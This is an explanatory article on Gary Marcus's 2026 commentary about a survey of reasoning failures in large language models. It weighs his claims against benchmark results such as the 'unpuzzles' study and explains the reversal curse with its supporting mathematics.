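# Gary Marcus and the 2026 review of reasoning failures in large language models

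## Marcus's claim and the review it rests on

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Google Gemini run on LLMs. People use them for problems in mathematics, programming and science, and researchers disagree about whether the models find the answers by reasoning, which means reaching sound conclusions through intermediate steps that follow from one another.

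In early 2026 three researchers published a survey of the experiments in which LLMs get such problems wrong. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) cites hundreds of papers, on tasks as simple as counting the letter "a" in a short sequence and as complex as planning a robot's movements. Within a week after the preprint appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote about it in his newsletter. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, he said that the survey confirmed what he had been writing for well over a decade, and that spending close to a trillion dollars had not changed the situation.

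Marcus's post dates from 10 February 2026. That evening, highplainsdem (2026) copied its byline into the Democratic Underground thread *A very pro-AI account on both Bluesky and X*. The review was already circulating by then, as the thread had started the night before with a post from an X account with 233,000 followers, whose owner found the review "uncomfortable".

### What the post claims

The post is short, and it runs together claims that need different kinds of evidence.

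Marcus's plainest claim is about performance. He writes that the latest deep learning systems, including those that companies market as reasoning systems, still have major problems with reasoning, and that the reviewers found these problems everywhere they looked. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and LLMs are one product of it. Anyone with access to today's models could check this claim by giving them the tests in the review and counting the mistakes.

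In the subtitle, Marcus says the review shows that close to a trillion dollars has not changed the breadth of the problem. A year earlier, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) had put the sum at about half a trillion. To support the claim that the breadth has not changed, one would want to compare how often models failed on the same tests before and after the spending. Song and colleagues classified failures and did not set out to make that comparison.

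Marcus also claims that LLMs are the wrong technology. He recommends the review to anyone who wants to know how far the field has to go "(and, implicitly, why LLMs aren't the right answer)", and he ends by urging Silicon Valley to look at alternatives. By "implicitly", he means that the review does not state this conclusion but that he expects readers to draw it from the whole catalogue of failures. A long list of failures does not establish the conclusion without evidence that they come from something inherent in LLMs and that some other design would avoid them.

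Much of the post is about how the industry treats its critics. Marcus names eight other researchers who doubt that LLMs will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. One is Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning, who had clashed publicly with Marcus over this subject in 2018. So the number of doubters has grown, though they don't all doubt the same thing, and the list is more evidence of opinion than of what models can do.

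Marcus also discloses that Goodman worked with him at Geometric Intelligence, Marcus's first startup. Metz (2016), in *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company*, reported its sale to Uber in December 2016, when it was two years old and had fifteen researchers, including Marcus and his co-founder Zoubin Ghahramani. If Goodman's more recent interests create any bias, it would be in the other direction. eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* lists him among the five founders of Humans&, an AI company. Humans& announced $480 million from investors including Nvidia on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026). Because these ties could suggest bias in either direction, it is better to look at the experiments.

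### The argument of 2012

The post opens with a quotation from *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), an article Marcus wrote for *The New Yorker* when deep learning had just begun to attract wide attention. Marcus now dates the article to December, but it appeared in November. He dated the passage to 25 November in an essay for Nautilus, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), and a blogger had quoted from the article by 27 November.

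In that article Marcus called deep learning important work, but only part of what an intelligent machine would need. He thought it had no way of representing causal relations, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way of drawing logical inferences. He also thought it would probably struggle to acquire abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to", and was a long way from using general knowledge about what objects are and what people do with them. The strongest systems of the day, such as Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, combined deep learning with many other techniques, including statistical methods and deductive reasoning.

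Marcus's reason for expecting these particular gaps goes back to his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, and he sets it out again in the Nautilus essay. A person who understands the equation x = y + 2 can work out x for any value of y, including a number they have never seen before. In Marcus's terms, the person binds a value to a variable and then performs an operation on it. Likewise, a person who is told that plonk implies queegle, and that queegle is false, can conclude that plonk is false without knowing what either word means. Marcus argued that the standard neural networks of the time had no mechanism for applying rules in this way, and needed large samples of cases to approximate a relation that they could have computed directly with a rule.

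This account can be tested. A system that has the rule should do equally well whatever names and numbers a problem contains, while one that has only approximated the rule from examples should do well on familiar cases and make mistakes on unfamiliar ones, even when the logic is the same. Many of the experiments in the 2026 review test for this difference.

Marcus wanted a hybrid, with neural networks handling perception and explicit symbols handling abstract reasoning. In *Deep Learning*, a longer appraisal of the field, Marcus (2018) explicitly rejected abandoning neural networks, which he had used at his own company. In 2018, he thought the earlier criticism had held up well, since later researchers had reproduced, on newer networks, weaknesses he first reported in 1998.

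The 2012 passage is harder to score than Marcus suggests, however, because it predates LLMs in their present form and gives no date or test for phrases such as "no obvious ways" and "a long way from". A critic could say that a model refutes the passage by writing out a valid deduction, and Marcus could reply that the same model gets the next one wrong. Settling the dispute would require testing specific models on specific tasks.

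### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, each represented by a number. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, producing even a whole essay one token at a time.

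In training, the network predicts each token of real text from the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the network gave the token that actually came next. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if P was 0.5 and about 4.6 if P was 0.01. The formula doesn't measure truth or validity. Any regularity that improves the prediction lowers the penalty, whether it is a rule of arithmetic or just a common turn of phrase. A single correct answer usually doesn't show which of the two a model has learned.

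Nearly all current LLMs use a design called the transformer, whose central part is self-attention. For each token, the network computes a score for how relevant every earlier token is, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses these to weight the information it mixes in from those tokens. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a well-trained network can draw heavily on "trophy" when it processes "it". Two features of this mechanism often appear in explanations of reasoning failures. Because the proportions add up to one, a larger share for one token leaves less for the rest, and Song and colleagues cite studies that attribute errors on complex tasks to this spreading of attention. The network also predicts forwards, so each token can draw only on earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. The order in which a prompt presents its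 facts can therefore affect the answer.

A model trained only to predict text will continue the text it is given. To make it answer questions, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the training favours the kind they rate highly.

A language model can draw on two stores of information, its weights and its prompt. The weights hold whatever the model retained from training and normally stay fixed while people use it. The prompt is the text available to the model during a particular exchange. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model has to retrieve "Canberra" from its weights. If the user pastes in a company's holiday rules and asks how many days a new employee gets, the answer is in the prompt and self-attention can pick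 it up directly. A model may easily make an inference when the facts are in the prompt but fail at the same inference when it has to retrieve them from its weights, so any report of a failure needs to specify which store the test involved.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. It began in 2022 as a prompting technique, when researchers found that models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and mathematics if the prompt included worked examples or just asked them to think step by step. The steps might help by leaving less to compute at once. A model that answers 17 × 24 immediately has only a single pass through the network to produce each token of the answer. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, both results become part of its input, and it only has to add them to get 408.

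Reasoning models, which started with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, produce such chains without being asked to. Their developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A reasoning model is still an LLM that emits one token at a time, but its training is different and it uses far more computation on each question.

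### Who wrote the review, and what counts as a failure

Peiyang Song is a student of computer science and robotics at the California Institute of Technology and did the work as a visiting researcher at Stanford. Pengrui Han, who contributed equally, was at Carleton College, and Noah Goodman is a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford. The review appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026 and as a preprint on 5 February. Song, Han and Goodman had presented an earlier version, *A Survey on Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2025), at a workshop on AI for mathematics at ICML 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. That version's abstract sorts failures by the kind of reasoning involved but not yet by the kind of failure.

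Song and colleagues define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. Because this definition is based on behaviour, researchers can apply it to a model's output without knowing what happened inside the network. This suits the field, since nobody can yet read a model's reasoning from its weights.

The definition is also broad. It sets no minimum error rate, so the catalogue can include a mistake that a model makes once in fifty attempts as well as one it makes every time. It does not require that people do better, and the review includes several errors precisely because humans are prone to them too. The definition even covers plain factual mistakes, although the review discusses hallucination, the confident invention of facts, in an appendix on failures outside reasoning.

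### The two axes

The review sorts failures along two axes, one of which is the type of reasoning. Informal reasoning covers intuitive judgment, including judgment about other people. Formal reasoning follows explicit rules, as in logic, mathematics and programming. Embodied reasoning covers where physical things are, how they move and what one can do with them.

The review also classifies failures by type, starting with how they look from outside. When a model simply does badly, the review calls the failure fundamental if it appears across many different tasks and comes from the model's architecture or training, and an application-specific limitation if it belongs to one domain. When a model seems to do well but its results change with a detail that should make no difference, the review calls this a robustness failure.

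The examples below all come from the review. The placing follows the authors' own labels, though several would fit in more than one column.

| | Fundamental | Application-specific | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informal** | Asked whether they would put more than 87% of a budget into social media, models choose a share near 87% | A team of AI agents gives 130 as a missing quiz score; the right answer is 60 | Two people each spend nine hours on chores; models lean towards "more" or "less" according to which word is in the question |
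| **Formal** | GPT-4 can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, cannot name her son | A salary problem requires a payment larger than the money left; one model reports a balance of −$200 | A model completes a piece of code, then fails when the function's name changes from `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase` |
| **Embodied** | Told that a house is inside an electric bulb, models still deny that the bulb is bigger | Shown a photograph of a living room, GPT-4V offers only a vague guess at whether a robot one metre wide can pass the sofa | Different wording of an instruction changes the plan that a model writes for a robot |

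In the quiz example, Sally has eight known scores that add up to 570, one forgotten score, and an average of 70. Nine scores averaging 70 add up to 630, so the forgotten score is 60. The agent that did the calculation counted the forgotten score twice, so it multiplied 70 by ten instead of nine, subtracted 570, and got 130. The slip is trivial, but the example falls under social reasoning because the system had more than one agent and none of them checked that answer.

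A reasoning model failed on the salary problem in a different way. Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent, donates three quarters of the remainder and then gives his daughter $700. The premise is faulty because he has only $500 left before the gift. The older type of model reported −$200 as the answer, while the reasoning model repeatedly retracted its own steps over more than 14,000 tokens. Neither flagged the faulty premise. Longer chains of thought changed the form of the failure but did not remove it, at least in the models the researchers tested.

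The columns overlap because "robustness" describes a symptom, while "fundamental" is a claim about causes. The chores question illustrates a framing effect and the budget question an anchoring effect. The review counts both as cognitive biases, which it classifies as fundamental failures that appear as a lack of robustness. A researcher can observe the symptom in an afternoon, but supporting the claim about causes takes much more work, and the gap between the review and Marcus's reading of it starts to matter here.

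### What "fundamental" means here

In the review, "fundamental" does not mean "impossible to repair in an LLM". If it did, the review would come close to supporting Marcus's view that LLMs are the wrong technology. The review describes fundamental failures as usually intrinsic to LLM architectures, but not all the causes it lists are architectural. It gives three causes for cognitive biases: the training text contains the biases of the people who wrote it, causal masking favours certain orders of presentation, and human raters pass on their own biases through feedback. Only causal masking is part of the architecture. A developer could in principle change the text or the raters and still have an LLM.

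The explanations for weak working memory and poor control of habitual responses include the dispersal of attention, the goal of predicting the next token, and the fact that LLMs learn from text without acting in the world. Again, some of these causes are more fundamental than others. Failures in counting support Marcus's claim better. The authors trace them mainly to tokens, how models encode positions in a text, and the composition of the training data, and they call for changes to the architecture.

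The review also lists remedies under almost every heading, from extra training data to outside software such as physics simulators. It reports that many of these help but few transfer well from one setting to another. It also acknowledges that several of the failures have no complete explanation, including the inability to combine facts and the brittleness of plans that several agents make together. The label "fundamental" is therefore best read as a well-motivated hypothesis about each failure, stronger in some cases than in others.

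Marcus's phrase about problems "everywhere they looked" also calls for care because the reviewers were looking for failures. A survey of papers about failures doesn't measure how often models succeed on ordinary tasks. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the literature, and so their survey, may over-represent some types of failure, and that it has too little on long, interactive exchanges, which are closer to real use. The failures are real, but the number of failures listed is poor evidence of how unreliable the models are overall.

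### What the authors want from it, and what they leave open

The review's stated purpose is to help fix reasoning failures. It compares studying them to fault-tolerance research in early computing and accident investigation in safety-critical industries, where engineers collect failures to build systems that survive them. It calls for researchers to connect each error to a mechanism inside the model. It also calls for a permanent set of tests that keeps the old hard cases, adds new ones, and runs on each new generation of models to show which failures persist. Marcus's claim about a trillion dollars would need this kind of record to support it.

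The review describes whether LLMs follow anything like a human procedure when they reason as controversial, and says it "does not aim to settle this hot debate". Marcus puts "reasoning" in quotation marks when he writes about LLMs, and the review offers no particular support for that and no argument against it. A high error rate would not decide the matter, since humans also make reasoning errors, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number.

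The debate was still open in the summer of 2026, and much of it concerned the chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several experiments suggesting that these written steps are a poor guide to how a model reaches its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University got useful results from chains made up only of dots. A team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in some openly available reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

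Kambhampati interprets the extra text as something like mumbling to jog one's memory: it makes the model more likely to retrieve something that looks like an answer, and its meaning is incidental. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this view, and says that in the company's mathematical work the model reasons as a human would. The experiments are evidence against treating a chain of thought as a faithful transcript of how the model reaches its answer, but they do not establish that the network has no orderly procedure, because one could run in its internal computations and leave little trace in the text. Researchers outside the companies cannot inspect the raw chains of the leading commercial models, and according to the Quanta Magazine essay, results from smaller open models may not carry over to them.

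Marcus and the reviewers are closer on the future of LLMs than on the nature of reasoning, but they still differ. Song told Live Science, in *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, that LLMs are clearly part of the route to AGI, although making them bigger is unlikely to fix every failure. Marcus's post goes further, both on the future of LLMs and on the state of present systems. He presents the findings as a judgment on the latest models, whereas the reviewers note that current evaluations mostly concern traditional LLMs and ask others to find out whether newer reasoning models still fail in the same ways.

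## Which models and studies the review draws on

Readers can check Marcus's claim about "the latest deep learning systems" against the review, because Song, Han and Goodman include an appendix of sample failures and often name the model that gave the wrong answer.

### The models and their dates

Most of the named models come from OpenAI. The table gives their release dates and what the review reports about each.

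| Model | Released | What the review reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | Predicts that Sam, who can see popcorn through a transparent bag, will believe the label "chocolate" |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son; sees no crime in a home surveillance video but advises calling the police |
| GPT-4V | September 2023 | Gives a vague answer on whether a robot can pass a sofa |
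| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | Reads a clock showing 5:45 as 9:00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Misjudges whether two circles overlap |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Solves many standard tests about other people's beliefs, but stumbles when the wording changes |
| o1 | December 2024 | Has "notable deficits" in physics problems |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Has the same deficits; misjudges what a person with a camera at a scenic viewpoint should do |

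The newest of these was a year old when the review came out, and OpenAI had since released o3 and GPT-5. The named versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini date from 2024. Some examples come from much weaker systems, such as Dolly, a small open model from April 2023. Dolly denied that flannel is more malleable than a baseball. More than half of the examples name no model. The part on formal reasoning names only GPT-4, so readers have to look up the original paper to find out which model miscounted the letter "a".

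Nearly four fifths of the entries in the bibliography are also older than o3-mini. By a hand count, there are about 473 entries, of which 73 date from before 2023, 86 from 2023, 214 from 2024 and 100 from 2025. The count is a rough guide, since the list also includes psychology classics and papers on training methods, and some preprints have later revisions. Still, OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, so researchers who finished a paper that year could have tested them only if they worked fast.

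In an appendix on emerging research, Song and colleagues acknowledge that "current evaluations predominantly address traditional LLMs", meaning models that go straight from question to answer. They contrast these models with o1 and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025.

The review does cover reasoning models, though. Besides the physics results, it cites a set of programming problems that are hard for even the best of them, and a study by Shojaee and colleagues in which their accuracy collapsed as logic puzzles grew longer. Another researcher disputes that study's design. The review also says that even reasoning models fail at counting. This evidence supports Marcus's claim that systems marketed as reasoning systems have these problems, at least for the early ones, but there is much less support for extending it to "the latest" systems.

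Some delay is hard to avoid in a survey, but it matters more if newer models stop making the same mistakes. The review contains hints that some of the mistakes fade. On a card-sorting test where the rule changes without warning, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 25.1% right after the change. The reviewers cite, among the remedies for such failures, a 2025 paper with a title that describes models that also process images as having "human-level cognitive flexibility" on the same test.

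### Simple tasks on older and newer models

A better test is to give older and newer models the same problems. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, using models released between early 2024 and April 2025. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which makes some of the models tested.

Part of the study used problems that a program generates at random, so that a model could not have seen the answers in training. The program can also make a problem longer without making any single step harder. The tasks included counting words or letters in a paragraph, choosing which of four true/false assignments makes a logical formula true, and planning a trip within a budget. The researchers generated twenty problems for each setting. They scored the counting and travel tasks with pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if at least one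 of five attempts succeeds, so those scores are generous.

| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one word in a short paragraph | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Count six words in a longer paragraph | 30% | 35% | 95% |
| Count one letter in a short paragraph | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Evaluate a formula nested up to 4 levels deep | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluate a formula nested up to 12 levels deep | 17% | 35% | 35% |
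| Plan a trip through 5 of 10 cities | 34% | 90% | 100% |
| Plan a trip through 8 of 20 cities | 0% | 5% | 75% |

At twelve levels, even o1 did little better on the formulas than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It was far better than GPT-4o at counting, but its accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in paragraphs over ten times as long.

Malek and colleagues offer the accumulation of small errors as one explanation for why a model that can do a short problem might fail at a longer one of the same kind. If a model gets each step wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per step, its chance of making no mistakes is 90% over ten steps, 37% over a hundred and 5% over three hundred. A system that had exactly the right rule but occasionally slipped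 would produce this same curve, and a tired person who knew the rule might too. Falling scores on longer problems are therefore weak evidence for Marcus's older theory that neural networks only approximate rules.

The models' written solutions are better evidence that they failed because they weren't following the right procedure, rather than because they slipped while following it. On the logic task, models often looked for quick ways to eliminate options instead of working through the formula. On the travel task, they tried a few routes and declared the problem impossible, or made up details that satisfied the constraints.

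The results need careful interpretation, however. The researchers wanted tasks that become unsolvable for leading models once the settings are high enough, so it is unsurprising that every model eventually failed. They describe the tasks as easy but tedious for people, although their main results include no human scores. The difficulty of the logic probably doesn't explain at least one odd result. When asked to pick the negation of a formula from four options, DeepSeek R1 scored 15% on the shallowest formulas, which is worse than guessing, and 82% on much deeper ones written with the same kind of symbols.

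### Puzzles made trivial

For the other part of the study, the researchers collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles". In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

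The chameleons can't all match. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two. These changes shift all three remainders after division by three by the same amount, so counts that start with different remainders always keep different ones. The starting remainders are 1, 0 and 2. If all the chameleons matched, two of the counts would be zero and so have equal remainders, which is impossible.

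The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now the purple and yellow ones can pair off, and everyone is maroon after fifteen meetings. o1 gave the right answer, but its solution was wrong. It missed the pairing and reused the argument about remainders, then concluded that all the chameleons could turn maroon just because that argument no longer ruled this out.

Four people marked the models' answers by hand. These are the scores for three companies' models, in order of release.

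| Model | Released | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 63.9% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 77.3% | 48.5% |

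Every model did better on the hard version than on the trivial one, which is good evidence for Marcus's view that these systems lean on familiar examples. But the share of unpuzzles that OpenAI's models got wrong fell from about 80% to 26% in eleven months. Testing the claim in Marcus's subtitle requires this kind of comparison, and on this test the spending does seem to have brought some improvement. Malek and colleagues conclude that the pattern of failure persists in reasoning models even though the numbers have improved. The newest model they tested dates from April 2025, so their results don't show how the models of 2026 would do.

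To test whether the models failed because they remembered the original puzzles, the researchers moved 64 of the unpuzzles into new settings while keeping their logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model did better on these versions than on the unpuzzles themselves: GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The familiar wording evidently caused some of the errors. It can't be the whole explanation, because o1 still missed 41% of the trivial problems in their new settings, although it had solved 77% of the corresponding hard puzzles.

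### What a list of failures leaves out

Song and colleagues write that researchers usually start with a simple test that exposes a glaring mistake, then build a larger evaluation to see how general the mistake is. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often models fail overall.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a catalogue lists 100 kinds of question, with no overlap between them, and a model gets half the questions of each kind wrong. If each kind makes up one in 100,000 of the questions people actually ask, these failures spoil 0.05% of the model's answers. If each kind makes up one in 200, they spoil 25%. The catalogue is the same in both cases. In general, the listed failures contribute an error rate of

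f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … + f₁₀₀e₁₀₀,

where fᵢ is the share of all questions that belong to kind i, and eᵢ is the model's error rate on that kind. The studies in the review estimate values of e for particular models. To get an overall rate one would also need the values of f, which depend on who is using the model and for what.

The length of the list is also a poor measure of progress. Suppose one model fails on half the problems of each kind and the next fails on only 1%. The error rate has fallen by a factor of fifty, but a researcher can still find examples of all 100 kinds of failure. Marcus may be right in this sense that a trillion dollars hasn't changed the breadth of the problem, but we could learn very little from that about whether the models had become more reliable.

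The review's explanations for why some failures are "fundamental" come mostly from the papers it cites, and they can be incomplete. For example, Malek and colleagues and the reviewers both attribute letter-counting errors partly to tokens, because a model that receives "strawberry" in fragments does not process its letters one by one. This probably does make the task harder, but o1 also works on tokens, and it counted letters perfectly in the paragraphs where the other models failed. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 15% on the short paragraphs, so writing out a chain of thought was not enough by itself.

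The review catalogues reasoning failures, which is not enough to establish the limits of transformers. That would take a mathematical proof, or experiments that change the architecture while holding the training fixed. An outside commentator named Nanni went further than the review when Live Science covered it, saying that "we've basically found the limits of transformers". In one relevant comparison that the review cites, GPT models were unable to reverse a fact, but BERT, an older Google model that learns by filling in missing words, did not have this problem. BERT is also a transformer, so the result suggests that the failure comes from how GPT models learn rather than from transformers as such.

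The retests on reasoning models that Song and colleagues ask for would also help check whether architecture causes the failures, because a reasoning model can have the same architecture as an ordinary LLM. A failure that disappears in such a model cannot have been caused by the architecture alone. If the failure persists, the architectural explanation becomes more plausible, though the data and the training goal could still be causes.

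### Tests to repeat on every new model

The catalogue is still useful. Researchers can't measure how often a failure occurs until someone has described it, and a failure found in one generation of models is worth checking for in the next. The review's appendix includes a question, taken from a 2024 preprint, about Alice, who has four sisters and one brother. Asked how many sisters the brother has, a model answers four instead of five because it leaves out Alice. In January 2026, the same journal published both the review and a newer paper from the group behind the preprint. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2026) uses natural variations of simple problems to expose the weakness, and it covers reasoning models as well. A review published a few months later could have cited more evidence of this kind.

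The reviewers call for a permanent set of tests and name the work of Malek and colleagues as the nearest existing example. The reviewers' online repository is not such a test set, because it collects papers rather than scores. The reviewers also suggest planting known traps in ordinary benchmarks, for example by adding misleading sections or combining problems from different fields.

Keeping old test cases risks contamination, because once questions are public, they and their answers can end up in the training data of later models. A future model might solve the chameleon unpuzzle because it was trained on the answer, and a perfect score would then be weak evidence of reasoning. Song and colleagues propose keeping some questions private, replacing others regularly, and drawing on annual competitions. Another option is a program that writes a new paragraph-counting or travel problem for each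 test. Such a program can be used to test new models for years, whereas any developer can now train on the 97 unpuzzles that the researchers at Google DeepMind have published.

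## Facts that models cannot reverse or combine

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, but a language model often can't. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on a statement of the form "A is B" usually fail when a question gives B and asks for A. Song and colleagues class this as a fundamental failure. It also bears on Marcus's 2012 prediction that deep learning would struggle with ideas such as "identical to".

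### Invented composers and real parents

Berglund and colleagues used fictional people to control what the model had learned. They had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences about these people. The name always came before the description for 30 of them and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The training data also gave 30 more facts in both orders, in case this helped the model learn that such facts are reversible.

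The researchers then asked about each person in both directions, using new wordings. These are the scores for the largest version of GPT-3.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because reproducing a whole description exactly is harder than reproducing a name. A model that scores zero could still have learned something, so the researchers checked the probability it gave the correct name after reading the description. That probability was no higher than for a random name from the same data. Larger models did no better, and neither did a small one trained on 40,000 sentences instead of about 3,600.

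The other well-known result concerns real people. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of the parents, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Even that score was generous, because they asked each question ten times and counted one correct answer as a success.

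The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. On those pairs, accuracy fell from 100% to 33%. The result fits the reversal curse but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not know in which order GPT-4's training data presented these facts. GPT-4's developers may also have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

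People also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in humans as stark as a drop from 96.7% to almost zero.

### Why learning "A is B" does not teach "B is A"

The training penalty, −log P, measures only how well the model predicts each token from those before it. If we treat the name in "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" as a single token A and the title as a single token B, the penalty for B depends on the probability the model gave B after A, so training raises that probability. No part of the penalty depends on the probability of A after B, because A never follows B in the text.

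The rules of probability don't require the two to rise together either. "B comes after A" and "A comes after B" describe different pieces of text, and for most sentences only one of them is good English. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "John is tall". A training method that treated both directions alike might also teach the model to write "tall is John".

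Zhu and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a very simple model. In its simplest form, the model is a table of scores Θ, with a row for each token it might have just read and a column for each token that might come next. The probability of token j after token i is

P(j | i) = exp(Θᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Θᵢₖ).

When B follows A in the training text, the penalty is −log P(B | A), which depends only on row A. Training therefore raises the score in row A, column B and lowers the other scores in row A. The score for the reverse question, in row B, column A, doesn't change. If there are 1,000 tokens and every score starts at zero, P(B | A) can rise from 0.1% to nearly 100% while P(A | B) stays at 0.1%.

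Real models represent each token by a long list of numbers, and these lists overlap a little, so training on one fact can slightly affect others. Zhu and colleagues proved that the effect on the reverse direction is small if the lists are long enough. Write L(t) for the training loss, meaning the average penalty, after training for time t, and R(t) for the penalty on the reversed fact. Then, with high probability,

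R(t) / R(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε,

where ε can be as small as one likes, provided the lists are long enough. For example, if ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a thousandth of its starting value, the penalty on the reversed fact is still at least 93% of what it was. This is true even though the training data in the proof contains every other pair in both orders. It matches what happened to GPT-3, which did not benefit from the 30 extra facts given both ways.

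The researchers extended the analysis to one-layer transformers under some simplifying assumptions, and their experiments on multi-layer transformers agreed with it. This work shows that the curse can arise from ordinary training without anything going wrong, though it is not a proof about GPT-4.

The problem almost disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each invented statement before the question, along with three worked examples, and every size of GPT-3 scored between 96.7% and 100%.

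Self-attention explains how this is possible. Suppose the prompt is "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" When the network first processes the title, it can mix in information from the name before it. When it reaches the title again in the question, it can attend to the first mention and retrieve the name. Causal masking doesn't prevent this, because the question comes after both the name and the title. The weights only have to encode a general procedure for finding a matching phrase and copying what was beside it.

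This is mixed evidence for Marcus's theory. Marcus had argued that standard networks have no mechanism for applying a rule to new cases, but GPT-3 reversed statements about people it had never encountered. Copying a nearby name is a modest achievement, though, and the model did not apply the same rule to the facts it was learning, a gap that people don't seem to have.

### BERT and reversed text

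BERT is trained to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. It may have to predict "Hawthorne" from the words after it in one round of training and "Melodies" from the words before it in another, so one sentence can teach it both directions. In *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023), Wu, Yang and Wang found that BERT was immune to the reversal curse, but they also describe language models struggling with deductions about the intersection and union of sets. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the curse partly to the training objective.

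Developers can also keep next-token prediction and change the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each passage twice, once forwards and once in reverse. They kept names and other chosen phrases intact, so "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would become something like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother's Tom Cruise". The reversed version makes the model predict the son from the mother. With the same total computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than standard ones.

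Zhu and colleagues warn that remedies which alter the data or the architecture might make a model worse at other things. But Golovneva and colleagues found that their reverse-trained models beat ordinary ones trained on the same text on standard tasks. That comparison somewhat favours reverse training, because it uses every word twice and so doubles the number of tokens the model learns from.

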